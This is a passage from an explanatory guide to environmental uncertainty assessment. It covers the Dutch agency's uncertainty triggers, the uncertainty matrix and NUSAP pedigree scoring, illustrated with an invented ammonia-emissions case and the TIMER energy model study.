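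Clients have a say in this. Van der Sluijs and colleagues tell the team to find out what the client requires at minimum and why, and whether the client wants a description or numbers. But Petersen and colleagues remind teams that the agency remains responsible for the scientific quality of the study. If the ministry in the example wanted a plain yes, the agency should still mention the 22%.

The team then goes through eight triggers, which are features of a problem that call for extra attention to certain uncertainties. The table lists the triggers and the recommended action, with answers for the invented case.

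| Trigger | What the team should do | Ammonia example |
|---|---|---|
| Some assumptions are critical | State the assumptions and the framing, and discuss how they affect the conclusions | Yes: the team assumes that farmers follow the spreading rules |
| The estimate is close to a legal limit or policy target | Describe the nature of the uncertainty, what it means for meeting the limit or target, and whether research could reduce it | Yes: the estimate is 8 kilotonnes below the ceiling |
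| A small change in the estimate could greatly affect costs, impacts or risks | As for a limit or target | Yes: above the ceiling, the government must take costly measures |
| People disagree about policy goals | Describe the role of values and of stakeholders' views and interests | No: the study tests compliance with a goal already set by law |
| The stakes are high | Describe how values may influence the choice of indicators and the conclusions | Yes: farm incomes and protected nature depend on the policy |
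| People disagree about the kind of knowledge needed | Describe where they differ most and how this affects the conclusions | Yes: some critics want measurements instead of calculations |
| The behaviour of natural or social systems is very uncertain | Be explicit about ignorance and controversies and what they mean for the conclusions | Yes: nobody knows how many farmers break the rules |
| The research method has typical uncertainties | Determine what they are | Yes: the model applies average emission rates to very different farms |

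Van der Sluijs and colleagues call estimates of uncertainty "particularly critical" when an indicator is close to a legal limit. The Guidance does not define "close", but it is best to judge the distance against the uncertainty. If the range in the example were plus or minus 4 kilotonnes instead of 20, the 8-kilotonne distance would be almost four standard deviations, and the team could safely write "below the ceiling".

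The triggers are less useful for setting priorities. Seven of the eight apply to the ammonia study, and many of the agency's subjects are similarly contested. A team would soon run out of time if it gave each trigger equal attention, so it still has to work out which uncertainties could change its conclusion.

Here the assumption about farmers is a good candidate. The range of plus or minus 20 covers errors in the livestock counts and emission rates, but assumes full compliance. If illegal spreading added 5 kilotonnes, the best estimate would rise from 120 to 125, and the chance of exceeding the ceiling would rise from 22% to about 38%. If the best estimate of 120 was right but the range should have been plus or minus 30, the chance would be about 30%. The error about compliance therefore matters more, and a team that reported only its model's range would have missed it.

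The team marks "partly" and continues. It uses the uncertainty matrix to sort its main uncertainties, then decides what it can do about them in the time available. Spending a few days on the inspectorate's records on manure spreading would probably help more than refining the livestock counts again. A long, unranked list would have been of little help in making this choice.

The Dutch statement on this theme includes value-ladenness among the uncertainties a team should map, but the English one omits the word. Someone who reads only the English checklist might think the mapping is purely technical, although values reappear in the triggers and the matrix.

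### Communication

For the last theme, the team identifies its audiences, decides which uncertainties matter to each, and checks how robust its main messages are. Petersen and colleagues advise teams to aim for conclusions that remain valid despite the uncertainties, and to discuss those conclusions before publication with management, experts and, where appropriate, members of the audience.

"Emissions were below the ceiling" fails this test. The team replaces it with "Emissions were probably below the ceiling, but there is a chance of at least one in five that they exceeded it." The team writes "at least" because illegal spreading could only raise the estimate. The minister needs this sentence to decide whether to prepare further measures. The farmers' organisation will also want to know what the team assumed about its members, and other researchers will want the calculation.

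These details can go in different layers of the publication, from press release to background report, as long as the layers are consistent. Crucial information belongs in the parts that most people read, such as the summary and conclusions. If the press release announced compliance and the 22% appeared only in an appendix, most readers would never learn of the uncertainty, even though the team had reported it.

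To catch careless reporting, Van der Sluijs and colleagues also ask whether the report contains "abracadabra", their word for steps without any stated reasoning. An example would be "Based on expert judgement, the uncertainty is 20 kilotonnes", if the team did not add who made the judgement and on what grounds. The ammonia team has settled the main message but not the wording for each audience, so it marks "partly" and goes on to the Quickscan.

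### When to answer, and what to publish

A team does not have to finish one numbered theme before starting the next. PBL's *Guidance Steps*, a page in the online edition of the long questionnaire, puts the Quickscan and the framing of the problem first. The team can then take the other steps in any order or at the same time, and can repeat them.

Several answers are only useful early on. The team has to settle the framing, the stakeholders' roles and the indicators before it designs its calculations, because changing them later may mean starting again. It should also make a first appraisal of the knowledge base while it can still collect more data or change the assignment. The uncertainty analysis runs through the whole study. Janssen and colleagues prefer teams to report on uncertainty throughout as well, and in the example the ministry heard about the weak data before the team had finished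 its estimate.

Before publication, the team reviews the whole study. Van der Sluijs and colleagues suggest asking who would disagree with the results, and whether the results would change if the burden of proof were reversed. In the ammonia study they would, because an estimate of 120 gives the ministry no reason to act if it presumes compliance until somebody proves otherwise, but a 78% chance of compliance is hardly enough if it wants proof. The agency cannot choose the burden of proof for the ministry, but it can point out that the verdict depends on that choice.

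Much of what the team has written during this work belongs in the published report, including its reasons for studying the problem separately from related ones, the possible effect of the aspects it left out, and the limitations of its indicators. The report should also state the assumptions, the important gaps in knowledge, and the uncertainties that matter for policy, with their possible consequences. The online edition adds dissenting and minority views. In the example, the team would report that the nature organisation doubts whether farmers comply with the rules, even if the team considers widespread violations unlikely.

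Petersen and colleagues do not tell teams to publish the marks or the completed forms. Some confidentiality is sensible, since a team may write more frankly about a stakeholder's interests if that stakeholder will not read it. But outsiders then cannot see where a team marked "hardly" and decided to stop, so only reviewers with access to the forms can check those decisions.

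## Classifying uncertainties in the matrix

The ammonia team sorts its main uncertainties with the uncertainty matrix, a table whose rows list where in a study uncertainty can arise and whose columns list the properties it can have. The sorting matters for the choice of method because, as Petersen and colleagues point out, a well-defined measurement error needs very different techniques from a natural process that researchers hardly understand.

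### Location, level and nature

Walker, Harremoës and colleagues proposed the original matrix in *Defining Uncertainty* (2003). They had noticed that analysts used different words for the same kind of uncertainty and the same word for different kinds, so outsiders could hardly tell what an analysis had covered. They define uncertainty broadly, as any departure from complete, deterministic knowledge of a system, and describe it by its location, level and nature.

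The location is the part of the analysis where the uncertainty arises. One location is the context, meaning the boundary around the problem, including how the question is framed. Another is the model, which has a structure (the relations its builders chose) and a technical side, where software or hardware can cause errors, as an early Pentium processor did in a broad range of calculations. Inputs are the data that describe the current situation and the outside forces that change it, and parameters are the constants in the equations. In the ammonia calculation, the number of cows is an input, while the emission factor for manure spreading (the share of nitrogen that escapes as ammonia) is a parameter. The model outcome accumulates the uncertainty from all the other locations.

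The level describes how much anyone can say about the uncertainty. The scale runs from complete certainty, which nobody attains, to total ignorance, where people do not know what they are missing. The matrix has columns for three levels in between. Analysts can express statistical uncertainty as a range with a probability. With scenario uncertainty, they can name possible outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to say how likely each one is. With recognised ignorance, they know there is a gap but know too little to build even a credible scenario.

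Natural scientists usually mean statistical uncertainty when they speak of uncertainty. Walker and colleagues warn that an analyst who considers only this kind assumes that the model's relations are reasonably good and that the data suit the situation. If either assumption is wrong, the deeper uncertainty deserves more attention than the statistical range. De Kwaadsteniet complained in 1999 that nobody had tested such assumptions rigorously enough.

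The nature of an uncertainty is either a lack of knowledge ("epistemic") or variability in the world. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If the coin is fair, people know that heads will come up half the time but cannot predict the next throw, which is variability. If the coin may be unfair, they also do not know how often heads will come up. Throwing the coin many times would reduce that uncertainty, but they still could not predict a single throw. The distinction therefore gives a team a rough idea of whether more research would help. It is only rough because research can also reveal unsuspected complications and so increase the uncertainty.

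Walker and colleagues presented the matrix as theory and left its application to case studies for later. The agency put its own version into the Guidance the same year, when the tool was still new and largely untried. Three of the paper's seven authors, Van der Sluijs, Janssen and Marjolein van Asselt of Maastricht University, also contributed to the Guidance.

### What the agency changed

Van der Sluijs and colleagues did not think any one typology was best for all purposes, and they adapted the matrix to the agency's work. Their main change was to add two columns, one for the backing of the knowledge base and one for the value-ladenness of choices. Walker and colleagues had mentioned both features briefly but left them out of the table. The agency added them because it considered them important for assessing and communicating uncertainty.

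Backing is how well the evidence and methods support a statement, and the team marks it as weak, fair or strong, using pedigree scores if necessary. The statement can be a result, such as "emissions were 120 kilotonnes", or a claim about the uncertainty, such as "the 95% range is plus or minus 20". This addition is useful because in the original matrix, a margin based on undocumented judgement, like those the reviewers found in 1999, would have gone under statistical uncertainty and looked like any other. In the agency's version, it would also be marked as having weak backing.

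Value-ladenness can be small, medium or large. It concerns choices about how to frame the question, select data, build models and word conclusions. If it is large in a part of the study that matters, the team has to find out whether other defensible choices would have led to a different conclusion. If so, the team may have to discuss the different perspectives explicitly.

The agency also added rows for expert judgement and data. Walker and colleagues had designed their list of locations for model-based studies, and Petersen and colleagues explain that judgement and data can often be clearly distinguished from the other locations. Inputs and parameters became subdivisions of the model, alongside its structure and its technical side. Scenarios have no row of their own because they can enter a study through the context, the model or an expert's judgement. The resulting matrix has eight rows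 and, counting every subdivision, eleven columns.

### Filling in the matrix

For each source of uncertainty, the team first finds the row that matches where it arises. The team then goes through the columns and enters a code wherever the description fits. The code is a letter for the source's importance followed by a number that identifies the source, so A2 means that source 2 is crucial. The team leaves out sources of little or no importance.

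In the second edition, A stands for crucial, B for average and C for moderate importance. "Average" and "moderate" are hard to tell apart. The 2003 wording is easier to apply, since B meant "important" and C "of medium importance".

A source of uncertainty can have a code in more than one column for its level and nature, because part of it may be statistical while another part is not. For backing and value-ladenness, one code each is usually enough. A source can also appear in several rows, and Van der Sluijs and colleagues allow it to have a different letter in each.

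The team explains its codes in a companion table. The left column briefly describes each source of uncertainty, and the right column explains its place in the matrix and its letter, with references where appropriate. This takes longer than entering codes alone, but a reader who sees only "A2" cannot judge whether the code is right.

The team also ranks the sources and marks those that definitely need further assessment. A first ranking can rely on general experience, and a later one on a sensitivity analysis. Petersen and colleagues caution that such an analysis often leaves out model structure and anything researchers cannot quantify. A team that relied on it alone would tend to rank parameters highest because they are easy to vary.

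Walker and colleagues admit that the matrix looks "conveniently small and handy" on paper but can take considerable work if analysts assess every part of a model. They advise matching the effort to the purpose. An ammonia model might contain separate emission factors for many types of barn and spreading equipment, and a team with two months could not discuss them all. The team would do better to enter only the sources that might change its conclusion about the ceiling.

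### Three sources in the ammonia estimate

The team's best estimate is still 120 kilotonnes, with a 95% range of plus or minus 20, and the ceiling is 128.

Source 1 is measurement error. The team takes its emission factor for spreading from field trials, whose results scatter around an average. The team can calculate this scatter, so it enters the source in the data row under statistical uncertainty. More trials would give a more precise average, which makes the uncertainty knowledge-related, but soil and weather differ from field to field, so the team also fills in the variability column. The backing is fair, because the measuring method is well established but the trials are few. The team gives the source a B. The source accounts for most of the range, but with this range alone emissions were still probably below the ceiling.

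Source 2 is a dispute about the emission factor. In this invented case, a second research group argues that the trials took place in unusually cool, calm weather and that the factor for ordinary farms should be a quarter higher. The range of plus or minus 20 covers the scatter in the trials but not the possibility that all of them were unrepresentative. Nobody can say how likely the second group is to be right, so this is scenario uncertainty in a model parameter. The backing is weak for both values. Value-ladenness is medium, because the team had to choose which trials to trust, and farmers and nature organisations both have an interest in that choice. The letter is A, because the higher factor could reverse the verdict.

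Source 3 is a process that the model leaves out. Crops can give off some ammonia, for instance when their leaves die. Suppose the team knows this but has no useful estimate of the amount. It enters recognised ignorance in the row for model structure and marks the backing as weak. The amount also varies with the weather, so both columns for nature apply. Importance is hard to judge because nobody knows the size of the effect. Walker and colleagues note that ignorance may be irrelevant if it concerns a minor component, but can also matter more than all the statistical uncertainty. The team settles on a provisional B.

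The relevant part of the matrix then looks like this, with backing and value-ladenness reduced to one column each:

| Location | Statistical | Scenario | Recognised ignorance | Knowledge-related | Variability-related | Backing | Value-ladenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model structure | | | B3 | B3 | B3 | Weak: B3 | Small: B3 |
| Model parameters | | A2 | | A2 | | Weak: A2 | Medium: A2 |
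| Data | B1 | | | B1 | B1 | Fair: B1 | Small: B1 |

In the companion table, the entry for source 2 might read: "Two research groups disagree about the emission factor for spreading. No trial has compared their values under normal farm conditions. The higher value would put our best estimate above the ceiling."

### From a cell to a method

Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined*, criticised the original typology by Walker and colleagues because it did not connect its classes with methods. An analyst could classify an uncertainty and still have no way to work out what it meant for the decision. The criticism of that paper is fair, but the agency had the Tool Catalogue to link uncertainties to methods. Van der Sluijs and colleagues tell the team to list its uncertainties and write the most suitable tool next to each one. Each tool's catalogue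 entry includes the types of uncertainty it can address.

According to PBL's *Web application Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication*, the catalogue described ten tools that RIVM had used or planned to use soon, and the agency intended to keep adding more. A table in the online edition matches the tools with the sorts and locations of uncertainty, but PBL advises users not to read it too strictly.

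For source 1, the team can use a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from their probability distributions. The results form a distribution of possible emissions. In this example, its standard deviation is about 10.2 kilotonnes, which gives the 22% chance of exceeding the ceiling.

For source 2, the team runs the calculation once with each factor. Suppose spreading accounts for 48 of the 120 kilotonnes. With a factor a quarter higher, it accounts for 60, and the total rises by 10% to 132. For simplicity, the team keeps the same standard deviation of 10.2 kilotonnes. The ceiling is now 4 kilotonnes, or about 0.39 standard deviations, below the estimate, and the chance that emissions exceeded it is about 65%.

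| Emission factor for spreading | Best estimate | Chance of exceeding 128 kilotonnes |
|---|---|---|
| The team's value | 120 kilotonnes | about 22% |
| A quarter higher | 132 kilotonnes | about 65% |

The ministry should see both rows. Emissions were probably below the ceiling with the team's factor and probably above it with the other factor, so the team can no longer write "probably below" without saying whose factor it used.

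The two results are better left separate unless experts are willing to state and defend the odds that each factor is right. A merged figure can then be useful, and the team should report the odds along with it. PBL describes a way to merge results from rival model structures, which would also work for rival factors. The analyst adds a switch to the Monte Carlo analysis that selects one of the alternatives at random in each run, for instance with equal chances. For the ammonia estimate, this would give a chance of exceedance of about 43%, halfway between 22% and 65%, and the team could write "probably below" again. But that wording would depend on giving the two research groups equal odds, for which the team has no evidence. Exceedance would become more likely than not if the team considered the higher factor almost twice as likely to be right as its own.

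Neither calculation is possible for source 3, because there is no distribution and no rival value to put into the model. Petersen and colleagues suggest exploring "what if" questions when information is lacking. The team could ask how much ammonia the crops would have to emit to change the verdict. With the team's own factor, another 8 kilotonnes, less than 7% of the total, would bring the estimate to the ceiling and make an exceedance as likely as not. The team can then ask a crop scientist whether 8 kilotonnes is conceivable, a much easier question than how much the crops actually emit. If it is conceivable, the report should mention the missing process as a reason emissions may have been higher.

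Walker and colleagues explain that a more complex model can produce a more uncertain result, because each new parameter needs enough data to estimate it. Without measurements of ammonia from crops, the team would mainly be adding a guess if it added the process to the model.

After choosing its methods, the team asks experts whether the methods are useful and feasible, and includes the resulting activities in the project plan. Petersen and colleagues also want the team to describe what it cannot do with the available money, time and expertise, and to discuss this with the end user early. The ammonia team would tell the ministry that two months is enough to calculate with both factors, but not to find out which is right.

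Analysts who work through the sources one at a time may assume that the effects simply add up and overlook how one source influences another, a drawback Norton and colleagues also raise. In the example, suppose illegal spreading adds 5 kilotonnes if the team's emission factor is right. If the factor is a quarter higher, the illegally spread manure also gives off a quarter more ammonia, so it adds 6.25 kilotonnes. Together, the two problems would bring the estimate to about 138 kilotonnes and the chance of exceedance to about 84%. The matrix has no cell for such combinations, so the team has to calculate the important ones separately.

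### When two analysts fill it in differently

Petersen and colleagues concede that deciding what form an uncertainty takes "is often a subjective and uncertain matter". They give no figures on how often analysts agree. A second analyst could reasonably have classified all three sources in the example differently.

Some of these differences are harmless. The error in the field trials arises in the data but ends up in the emission factor, so the second analyst might enter source 1 under model parameters. The team would still use the same Monte Carlo analysis, and the choice of row matters little as long as nobody counts the source twice.

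Disagreements about the level matter more. If the second analyst treats the disputed factor as statistical uncertainty, the ministry gets a single figure of perhaps 43% instead of two figures on either side of 50%. The second analyst might also trust a crop scientist who says crops emit between 0 and 4 kilotonnes. Source 3 would then become scenario uncertainty, and the team could calculate that the upper end would raise the chance of exceedance from 22% to about 35%.

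The nature of an uncertainty can be just as debatable. The ministry is asking about last year's emissions, so the uncertainty about farmers who break the spreading rules is largely a lack of knowledge. The farmers have already spread their manure, and the inspectorate's records could show something about how they did it. For a forecast, the variability of their behaviour would matter more. Walker and colleagues list human behaviour as a source of variability, so an analyst might conclude that research cannot do much about the uncertainty even for last year, and the team might then not consult the records. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher often decides where to draw the line between lack of knowledge and variability, and that this choice can be decisive for the outcome of the assessment.

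If two analysts can fill in the matrix so differently, the number of A's can't be used to judge which of two studies is more reliable. The matrix is still useful for finding out what the analysts disagree about. By comparing their completed matrices and the reasons in the companion tables, they can see that they disagree about whether anyone can give odds on the higher emission factor. Otherwise, they might argue in general terms about whether the ammonia estimate is "uncertain". They can then ask an expert about the odds, and report both treatments if the question is still open.

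A second matrix is also likely to contain sources of uncertainty that the first analyst missed. Walker and colleagues therefore want reviewers to apply the matrix again during peer review. They hope this will reveal gaps in the team's knowledge and overconfidence, such as a belief that the model's structure is complete.

The reviewers should preferably come from outside the team. Norton and colleagues object to placing certainty and ignorance on a single scale, because someone can be certain and still be wrong. If no one on the ammonia team had heard of the second research group, they might all have entered the emission factor as statistical uncertainty with strong backing, and their matrices would have agreed even though everyone had missed the dispute.

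## Scoring the strength of the evidence

In the matrix, the ammonia team rates the backing for each estimate as weak, fair or strong, but a "weak" rating doesn't identify the problem. With NUSAP, the notation Funtowicz and Ravetz devised, the team breaks this judgement into smaller ones and scores each. The agency included NUSAP in the Tool Catalogue, so its use was optional.

### The five parts of NUSAP

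The letters stand for Numeral, Unit, Spread, Assessment and Pedigree. For the ammonia estimate, the numeral is 120, the unit is kilotonnes of ammonia a year, and the spread is plus or minus 20. The assessment could be "optimistic", because the team assumes that all farmers follow the spreading rules. The pedigree is a set of scores for how the number came about and how much support it has.

In the Tool Catalogue, van der Sluijs and colleagues explain that the first two parts can carry more information than they usually do. A numeral can be deliberately rough, such as "a million", which readers don't take as an exact count. A unit can include a date, as it should for money. The assessment can also be a number. In some experimental fields, researchers give one margin for random error and another for systematic error, which pushes all the measurements in the same direction. The second margin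 belongs under assessment. Researchers can estimate it well only in retrospect, when it may turn out larger than they thought.

A margin of error can mislead on its own because two numbers with the same margin may be based on very different evidence. Suppose two teams each report plus or minus 10%, one from thousands of measurements and the other from a colleague's guess. A reader who sees only the margins would trust both numbers equally.

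A wide spread may come mostly from variability in the world rather than from poor knowledge. If a poorly supported input hardly affects the result, the team can usually leave it alone. The team therefore needs to know both how much an input contributes to the uncertainty and how strong the evidence for it is.

### A pedigree matrix for emissions data

Experts score the pedigree using a table that describes in words what each score means on each criterion. The table below, slightly shortened, is the one for emissions data in the Tool Catalogue. Risbey, Van der Sluijs and Ravetz adapted it from work by the ecologist Erle Ellis and colleagues on village ecosystems in China.

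| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the desired quantity | Controlled experiments and many direct measurements | Best practice in a well-established discipline | Comparison with independent measurements of the same variable over a long domain |
| 3 | Good measure | Field data or a small sample of direct measurements | Reliable, common method, or best practice in a young discipline | Comparison with independent measurements of a closely related variable over a shorter period |
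| 2 | Good correlation, but a different quantity | Modelled or indirect data | Acceptable method, but limited agreement on its reliability | Comparison with measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weak correlation | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary method of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

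"Proxy" is how closely the quantity researchers measured matches the one they need. "Empirical basis" is how much they used direct observations. The "method" score depends on the standards of other specialists in the field, and "validation" is how far anyone has checked the number against independent sources. A number can score well on one criterion and poorly on another. For example, a laboratory could measure emissions from one type of manure very accurately, but the result could still be a poor proxy for emissions on a windy field.

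Other kinds of information need other criteria. A number in an energy scenario for 2050 may depend more on theory than on measurements, so it makes sense to score the theory as well.

### Asking experts for scores

An analyst can interview experts one at a time or bring them together in a workshop. Van der Sluijs and colleagues estimate one to five hours per interview, depending on the number of inputs and the complexity of the case, and recommend a day to a day and a half for a workshop. Preparation can take much longer. The analyst should always ask for the reason behind each score and record it with the score. If the experts disagree, the analyst should find out whether they belong to competing schools of thought.

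The choice of experts matters because the scoring remains partly subjective. People also tend to give high scores to numbers they or their institute produced. Van der Sluijs and colleagues recommend trained facilitators and an open process to prevent this.

The scores are meant to show the limits of knowledge in a field, so a careful researcher in a field with few data will still get low ones. Van der Sluijs and colleagues use the term "physics-envy" for the mistake of judging whole disciplines by such scores. Careless work can still get a high score, because the experts do not examine how well somebody carried out a particular measurement.

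### Two inputs to the ammonia estimate

Suppose the ammonia team asks several experts to score its two main inputs, the animal numbers and the emission factor for spreading, and the experts agree on the scores. The team adds up each input's scores and divides the total by the maximum of 16 to get the input's strength. It also calculates how much each input contributes to the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the result.

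| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 14/16 = 0.88 | 15% |
| Emission factor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7/16 = 0.44 | 85% |

In this invented case, the animal numbers score well because farmers report their livestock every year and the team can compare the totals with milk and slaughter figures. The emission factor gets a 2 for proxy because conditions in the trials differed from those on ordinary farms. It also gets a 2 for empirical basis because the team had to estimate a national average for soils and equipment that nobody had tested. The measuring technique is well established, but two research groups disagree about how to derive a national factor from the trials, so the method gets a 2. For validation, the team has only measurements of ammonia in the air, which are a very indirect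 check.

The team then plots both inputs on a diagnostic diagram. The vertical axis shows how much an input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. The horizontal axis shows the strength of its evidence, from 1 on the left to 0 on the right. Animal numbers are at the bottom left because their evidence is strong and their contribution is small. The emission factor is near the top and slightly right of the middle. This puts it in the upper right part of the diagram, which the diagram's developers call the "danger zone" and which has no sharp boundary.

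The variance shares alone are enough to show that better livestock counts would hardly help. The standard deviation of the estimate is 10.2 kilotonnes. If the team knew the animal numbers exactly, it would fall to about 9.4, and the chance that emissions exceeded the ceiling would fall from 22% to about 20%. Halving the standard deviation due to the emission factor would reduce the total to about 6.1 kilotonnes and the chance to about 10%, provided the best estimate stayed at 120. (These figures assume that errors in the two inputs are independent.)

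The pedigree also shows where the emission factor is weak. The factor scores lowest on validation, so the team should first look for existing independent measurements, such as foreign trials under similar conditions. New trials on ordinary farms would improve the proxy and the empirical basis and could settle the dispute between the research groups, but they would come too late for this study.

The low strength is also a reason to doubt the 85%, which reflects only the scatter in the trials. Knowing little about an input can therefore make it look less important in the diagram than it is.

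### The TIMER energy model

The largest test of NUSAP at RIVM came before the Guidance and concerned TIMER, a model of world energy use. TIMER was part of RIVM's larger environmental model, IMAGE, and had helped to produce emission scenarios for the IPCC. In *Uncertainty management in complex models*, Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002) describe how they assessed TIMER's projection of carbon dioxide emissions in one of these scenarios, B1.

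TIMER had 300 input variables, too many for experts to discuss one by one, so the researchers first ran a sensitivity analysis with the Morris method, which changes one input at a time from many different starting points. The method needs relatively few runs and no probability distribution for each input, and it can reveal when the effect of one input depends on the values of others. They varied each input between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal value. About a third of the inputs had a substantial effect on emissions, and many of the effects depended on other inputs.

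For the scoring, the researchers selected the inputs that had proved sensitive in the Morris analysis and those that one of TIMER's modellers had named as key uncertainties in an interview. They grouped these 39 parameters into 18 clusters and described each cluster on a card.

Nineteen experts in energy and uncertainty assessment met for two days in June 2001. They discussed the cards one at a time in three parallel groups, and then each expert filled in scores individually. They used the four criteria from the emissions matrix and a fifth, theoretical understanding. They also judged how far each parameter depended on preferences, optimism or political considerations.

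Three inputs came close to the danger zone:

- Structural change in the economy strongly affects energy demand, but TIMER represented it in a highly simplified way, with little theory or data behind it.
- The population scenario had slightly better support, though still only moderate.
- "Autonomous energy efficiency improvement", the gain in efficiency that does not come from higher energy prices, had fairly weak theory and few data to check it against.

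Experts on energy models would probably have suspected these three anyway, and Van der Sluijs and colleagues write that the result makes intuitive sense. The scores were more useful for showing what was weak about each input. Validation scores were consistently low across the parameters, and theory scored slightly higher than empirical basis. The researchers inferred that the field was still young and that its emission projections were more likely to keep changing than to converge.

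Most of the average strengths fell between 0.3 and 0.6, so the diagram did not separate strong parameters from weak ones very well. The vertical axis is also harder to interpret than in the ammonia example, because the researchers varied every input by the same percentage. World population may have been near the top partly because they allowed it to be 50% higher or lower, which is a very wide range for a population forecast. Using realistic ranges for each input could have produced a different order.

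Agreement between the experts was also less informative than it looked. Scores tended to be closer within groups than between them, sometimes much closer, which the researchers attributed to the discussions. With only one group, they would have missed this and might have taken the agreement as a sign of solid knowledge. On some parameters the experts disagreed even within groups, for instance on how value-laden the estimate of the initial gas resources was. Lack of expertise probably doesn't fully explain this, since people who rated themselves highly competent disagreed too. Van der Sluijs and colleagues interpreted the wide differences as a sign of ignorance about the parameters, though some experts may also have read the scoring table differently.

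The study's workshop alone took 38 working days if all the experts attended both days, not counting the sensitivity analysis, the cards and the processing of the scores. A national climate research programme commissioned the project. The full report, *Uncertainty assessment of the IMAGE/TIMER B1 CO2 emissions scenario* (van der Sluijs, Potting and colleagues, 2002), has 13 authors and 225 pages. It also covers a checklist for model quality and a comparison of six energy models.

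In a survey after the workshop, 62% of respondents called it useful and 38% very useful, and all of them said they would like more workshops of this kind. These answers show that people who had given two days to NUSAP liked it, but not that the model improved afterwards.

The developers were not entirely consistent about whether NUSAP suits complex models. They concluded in 2002 that it does, but in 2004 the Tool Catalogue listed as a weakness that it works only for simple calculations with few parameters, and added that perhaps no method can deal effectively with the uncertainty in complicated calculations. *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model based Environmental Assessment* (van der Sluijs et al., 2005) again argued, from four case studies, that NUSAP also works for complex models. Its use on the TIMER model suggests that it can, but only if a sensitivity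 analysis first narrows the parameters to a set small enough for a group of experts to discuss.

### Objections to averaging the scores

The analyst gets a single figure for strength by adding up scores that are only ranks. A 4 is better than a 3, but nobody has established that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. The size of the steps can change which of two inputs looks stronger. Suppose one input scores 4, 4, 1 and 1 on the four criteria, for a total of 10, and another scores 2 on all four, for a total of 8. If scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 were instead worth 0, 1, 3, 3.5 and 4 points, the scores would still rank in the same order, but the first input would total 10 and the second 12.

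Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. An input that scores 4 on three criteria and 0 on validation has the same strength as one that scores 3 on all four, although nobody has checked the first against independent data. Equal weights make this worse if validation is the criterion that matters most for that input. Averaging across experts can hide disagreement in the same way. If half of them give a 0 and the other half a 4, the average is 2, a score that none of them gave.

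The developers recognised some of these problems and used the kite diagram to show disagreement between experts. The diagram is a polygon with one axis for each criterion and a score of 0 at the centre. The area within the lowest scores is green, the area between the lowest and highest scores is amber, and the rest is red. Readers can therefore see which criteria are weak and where experts disagree, without any averaging. One very low score can greatly shrink the green area, so a lighter shade shows what the area would be without that score.

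Van der Sluijs and colleagues address the weights by advising analysts to go back to the separate scores of any input that looks important in the diagnostic diagram and consider which criteria matter most for it. This is a good answer if the analyst uses the diagram only to decide what to examine first. But an input whose average hides a serious weakness may not look important in the diagram, so it is safer to check every input's separate scores.

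In the ammonia example, animal numbers score higher than the emission factor on every criterion, so they have the higher average strength whatever the weights and however large the steps between the scores. A team can easily check whether one input in any pair scores higher on every criterion. If neither does, the team should not rely on a small difference in average strength.

### Use in routine reports

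The developers wanted to use pedigree scores in routine work. To assess the emissions data in the *Milieubalans*, Risbey, van der Sluijs and Ravetz designed a method that combined a Monte Carlo analysis with pedigree scores. They described it in *A protocol for assessment of uncertainty and strength of emissions data* (2006), which first appeared in 2001. They also applied NUSAP to emissions of volatile organic compounds from paint, in *Uncertainty Assessment of VOC Emissions from Paint in the Netherlands* (2005). The Tool Catalogue also lists a 2004 assessment of Dutch emissions of nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide and ammonia as a NUSAP case study.

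Published emission figures from later years mainly give the spread. The Netherlands must report its greenhouse gas emissions every year under the UN climate convention. According to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Uncertainty in the Netherlands' greenhouse gas emissions inventory* (2009), the yearly uncertainty assessment used the IPCC's "Tier 1" approach, which combines the margins of the separate sources with a formula. The national Pollutant Release and Transfer Register gave margins of plus or minus 3% for carbon dioxide, 25% for methane and 50% for nitrous oxide. One study behind the register's figures, on acidifying compounds, may well have been the 2004 assessment.

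The TIMER scores do not seem to have become a standard part of the model's documentation either. The international agricultural assessment IAASTD, which used IMAGE, mentions the 2001 study as a "separate project" in *Looking Into the Future for Agriculture and AKST*. Its own overview of the major uncertainties in IMAGE consists of short descriptions such as "Income growth (GDP)".

Pedigree scoring came closest to being used in a regular report with the agency's Fifth Environmental Outlook. Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2011), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments*, used a pedigree matrix to examine the assumptions behind one of the Outlook's indicators, deaths and emergency hospital admissions due to ozone. But this was a demonstration of a new method on a single indicator, and it again required a workshop to identify the weakest links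 in the calculation.

This suggests that pedigree scoring was still done mostly by specialists, although some teams may have used it without publishing the scores. The Tool Catalogue said in 2004 that few people practised NUSAP and that there were no settled guidelines for doing it well. It named only five experts at RIVM, including Petersen and Janssen.

The amount of work is a more likely explanation than a lack of interest among readers, at least for the full procedure with a workshop. *Uncertainty Communication in Environmental Assessments* (Wardekker and colleagues, 2008) reports that people who work between science and policy in the Netherlands appreciated qualitative information such as pedigree charts.

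The Tool Catalogue also describes a version that takes much less work, a "back of the envelope" sketch in which analysts score their own numbers. The ammonia team could score its two inputs this way in an afternoon, but it would be judging an emission factor that it had derived itself, and would be tempted to score it too high.

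## Reporting uncertainty to policy readers

The ammonia team now has two rival estimates, a completed matrix and a set of pedigree scores, and has to decide how much of this to show the ministry. Users of the Guidance's first edition wanted more practical help with this step. *Uncertainty Communication* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Wardekker, 2007) supplied the background, and *Guide for Uncertainty Communication* (Wardekker, Kloprogge and colleagues, 2013) condensed the advice into 41 hints and questions. Writers who follow the guide decide who their readers are, and what matters to those readers and when, early in the study, while they can still collect missing information. They decide where in the publication to put it, and in what form, when they start writing.

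### Who reads, and what matters to them

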